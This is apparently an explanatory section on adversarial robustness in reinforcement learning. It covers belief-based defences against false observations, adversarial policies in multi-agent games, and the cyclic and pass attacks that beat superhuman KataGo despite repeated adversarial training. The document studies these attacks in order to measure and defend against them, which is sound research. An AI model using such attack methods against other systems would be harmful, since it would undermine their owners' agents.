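An agent with memory has some protection against false images, because a ball can't jump from the bottom of the screen to the top between two frames. Belief-based defences such as belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng published in 2024, make this reasoning explicit. The agent updates its list of possible true states at every step:

1. Remove every state from which the adversary couldn't have produced the current observation.
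2. Choose an action and work out where it leads from each remaining state. These new states form the next list.

Suppose an agent moves along a row of numbered squares and the adversary may misreport its position by one square. The agent sees 3, so it must be on 2, 3 or 4. It steps right, which puts it on 3, 4 or 5. If it now sees 3 again, it must be on 3 or 4, because the new observation rules out 5 and the first observation, combined with the step, rules out 2.

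The agent then takes the action with the best worst case over the list. Venkatesh and colleagues measured how much this rule helps and hurts on three tasks: a 5 × 5 grid, a continuous version of the grid, and pole balancing. On the 5 × 5 grid, the agent loses 1 per step, gains 10 at the gold and loses 10 at a bomb, and the adversary may report any neighbouring square. The table gives average returns over 500 training runs for the 5 × 5 grid, 10 for the continuous version and 5 for pole balancing.

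| Task | Agent | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | Ordinary | 7 | −612 |
| 5 × 5 grid | Belief and worst-case rule | −687 | −435 |
| Continuous grid | Ordinary | 4.1 | −20.8 |
| Continuous grid | Worst-case rule without memory | −0.6 | −26.0 |
| Continuous grid | Belief and worst-case rule | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Pole balancing | Ordinary | 500 | 300 |
| Pole balancing | Belief and worst-case rule | 500 | 459 |

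The attackers on the 5 × 5 grid were learned adversaries. On the other two tasks, the attacker tried 32 false observations at each step and used the most harmful one.

On the continuous grid, the defence works when the agent uses the belief, but is worse than no defence when it doesn't. Without memory, the agent has to guard against every state near the observation, including many it could not have reached given its earlier movements.

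On the 5 × 5 grid, the list stayed too long even with no attacker, holding between three and four squares on average after each observation. Some of these were next to the bomb, so the agent hesitated, and about 70% of its episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. Of the 500 agents, 268 earned a lower return without an attacker than against any of the 21 learned attackers. The loss is probably so large because a one-square error matters a lot on such a small map. Sun and Zheng's own agents lost much less on Atari games without an attack, scoring 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong and 28.8 instead of 34 in Freeway.

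These experiments again show that an attack must take the defence into account. The agent's average return on the 5 × 5 grid was −159 against attackers that saw only its true position, and fell to −435 when they could also see the agent's list.

The method may not need robust training. On the pole-balancing task, adding the belief and the worst-case rule to an ordinary agent, without changing its weights, kept its return at 500 under both random noise and the 32-candidate attack. However, the method adds computation to every decision. Decisions took 2.3 times as long as an ordinary agent's on the continuous grid, 6.8 times as long on the 5 × 5 grid and about 34 times as long in pole balancing. These tasks have at most four input numbers, and a search over possible Atari screens would be much larger.

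A wider perturbation set makes the list longer and the agent more cautious. In a short trial on the continuous grid, with three training runs per setting, the belief-based agent's natural return was −3 at a budget of 0.25 and below −10 at the two largest budgets, 0.4 and 0.5. An ordinary agent's natural return was 4.5. In pole balancing with false readings of the pole's angle and speed, the lowest average return was 500 at a budget of 0.05 but fell to 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15.

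The belief also depends on the perturbation set in a more basic way, because the agent has to know the adversary's limits to remove states that couldn't have been disguised as the current observation. If the adversary exceeds those limits, the agent may remove the true state and plan for the wrong ones. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore place diffusion-guided attacks outside the scope of their results. The agent could still use its belief to detect a single false frame that contradicts its own movements, but a consistent series of false frames would be much harder to detect.

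### Attacks through legal moves

In games with several players, an opponent can attack an agent by using legal actions to create situations that the agent handles badly. The agent still sees the true state, so B(s) contains only s, and a certificate against observation perturbations holds trivially. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to make one particular agent, the victim, play badly.

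Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied this threat in 2020, in contests between simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against themselves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an adversary in such a simulation can often win by causing only small changes in the victim's actions. The victims in the 2020 study also played below human level, so they might have been vulnerable because they lacked skill.

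Access to the victim's network makes such an attacker much quicker to train. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers in a simulated football game. Those that could see the victim's internal activations did as well after 5 million steps as those without this access did after 50 million. Developers always have this access to their own agents, so they can search for weaknesses faster than most outsiders.

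### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a demanding test of whether highly skilled programs are also robust, because the best ones are far stronger than any human. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program when these studies began, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps per move, called visits. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

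Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and it faced stronger versions of KataGo as its win rate rose.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary led KataGo to pass when the score favoured the adversary, which ended the game. The researchers then added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

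Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different weakness. The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary then encircles KataGo's ring of surrounding stones, and KataGo fails to save them despite many opportunities. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

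This *cyclic* attack won 97% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a move can take more than an hour. The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's practice games from cyclic positions, and they later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a defended version from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

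*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes two new adversaries that beat KataGo's December 2023 network. One used another cyclic attack, and the other used a new attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo's developers added positions from both to the training data. By May 2024, the first adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the second's from 91% to 0%. Another cyclic adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games. It needed only 293 GPU-days of additional training because it started from an earlier adversary.

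Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, similar to training against a learned adversary, in which KataGo and its adversary trained in turn. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but new adversaries still defeated it.

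The table compares these results. The adversary's computation includes that of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation (GPU-days) | Program's computation (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 21,681 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 | 25,888 |
| KataGo, December 2023, cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 33,482 |
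| KataGo, December 2023, two-stone attack | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 33,482 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 41,511 |
| After nine rounds, next adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 7,337 | 28,296 |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 1,401 | 28,296 |

Each adversary in the table used between 5% and 26% as much computation as the program it attacked. This comparison overstates the computation used for defence, since nearly all of KataGo's computation went into learning to play Go well. Still, the defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the last row won only 4% of games when the program had 4,096 visits, whereas the original cyclic attack kept working at far higher visit counts. But the next adversary in the series won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

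The nine rounds also provide a rare measurement of how much computation it takes to train against a wider set of attacks. They raised the program's total computation by 31%, from 21,681 to 28,296 GPU-days. Only 282 of the added GPU-days trained the program, and the rest trained its adversaries. The program also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the undefended network when both used 4,096 visits.

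Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the cyclic attack. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer confirmed that even the separately trained adversary's unusual-looking attack was cyclic. A person who has learned to capture the inner group before the ring closes can beat all the variants, but the network seems to learn a separate response to each one. It had plenty of cyclic positions to learn from, so a shortage of examples alone doesn't explain the failure.

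The type of network doesn't explain the weakness either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This result is less striking than the others because the program had only 563 GPU-days of training, while its adversary had 2,632, mostly from the earlier attack on KataGo. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program's only opponent has the same weaknesses.

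The proposed remedies aim for more variety by training against a much larger collection of attacks, keeping a population of different strategies (as policy space response oracles do), or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. The first depends on finding attacks faster. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them.
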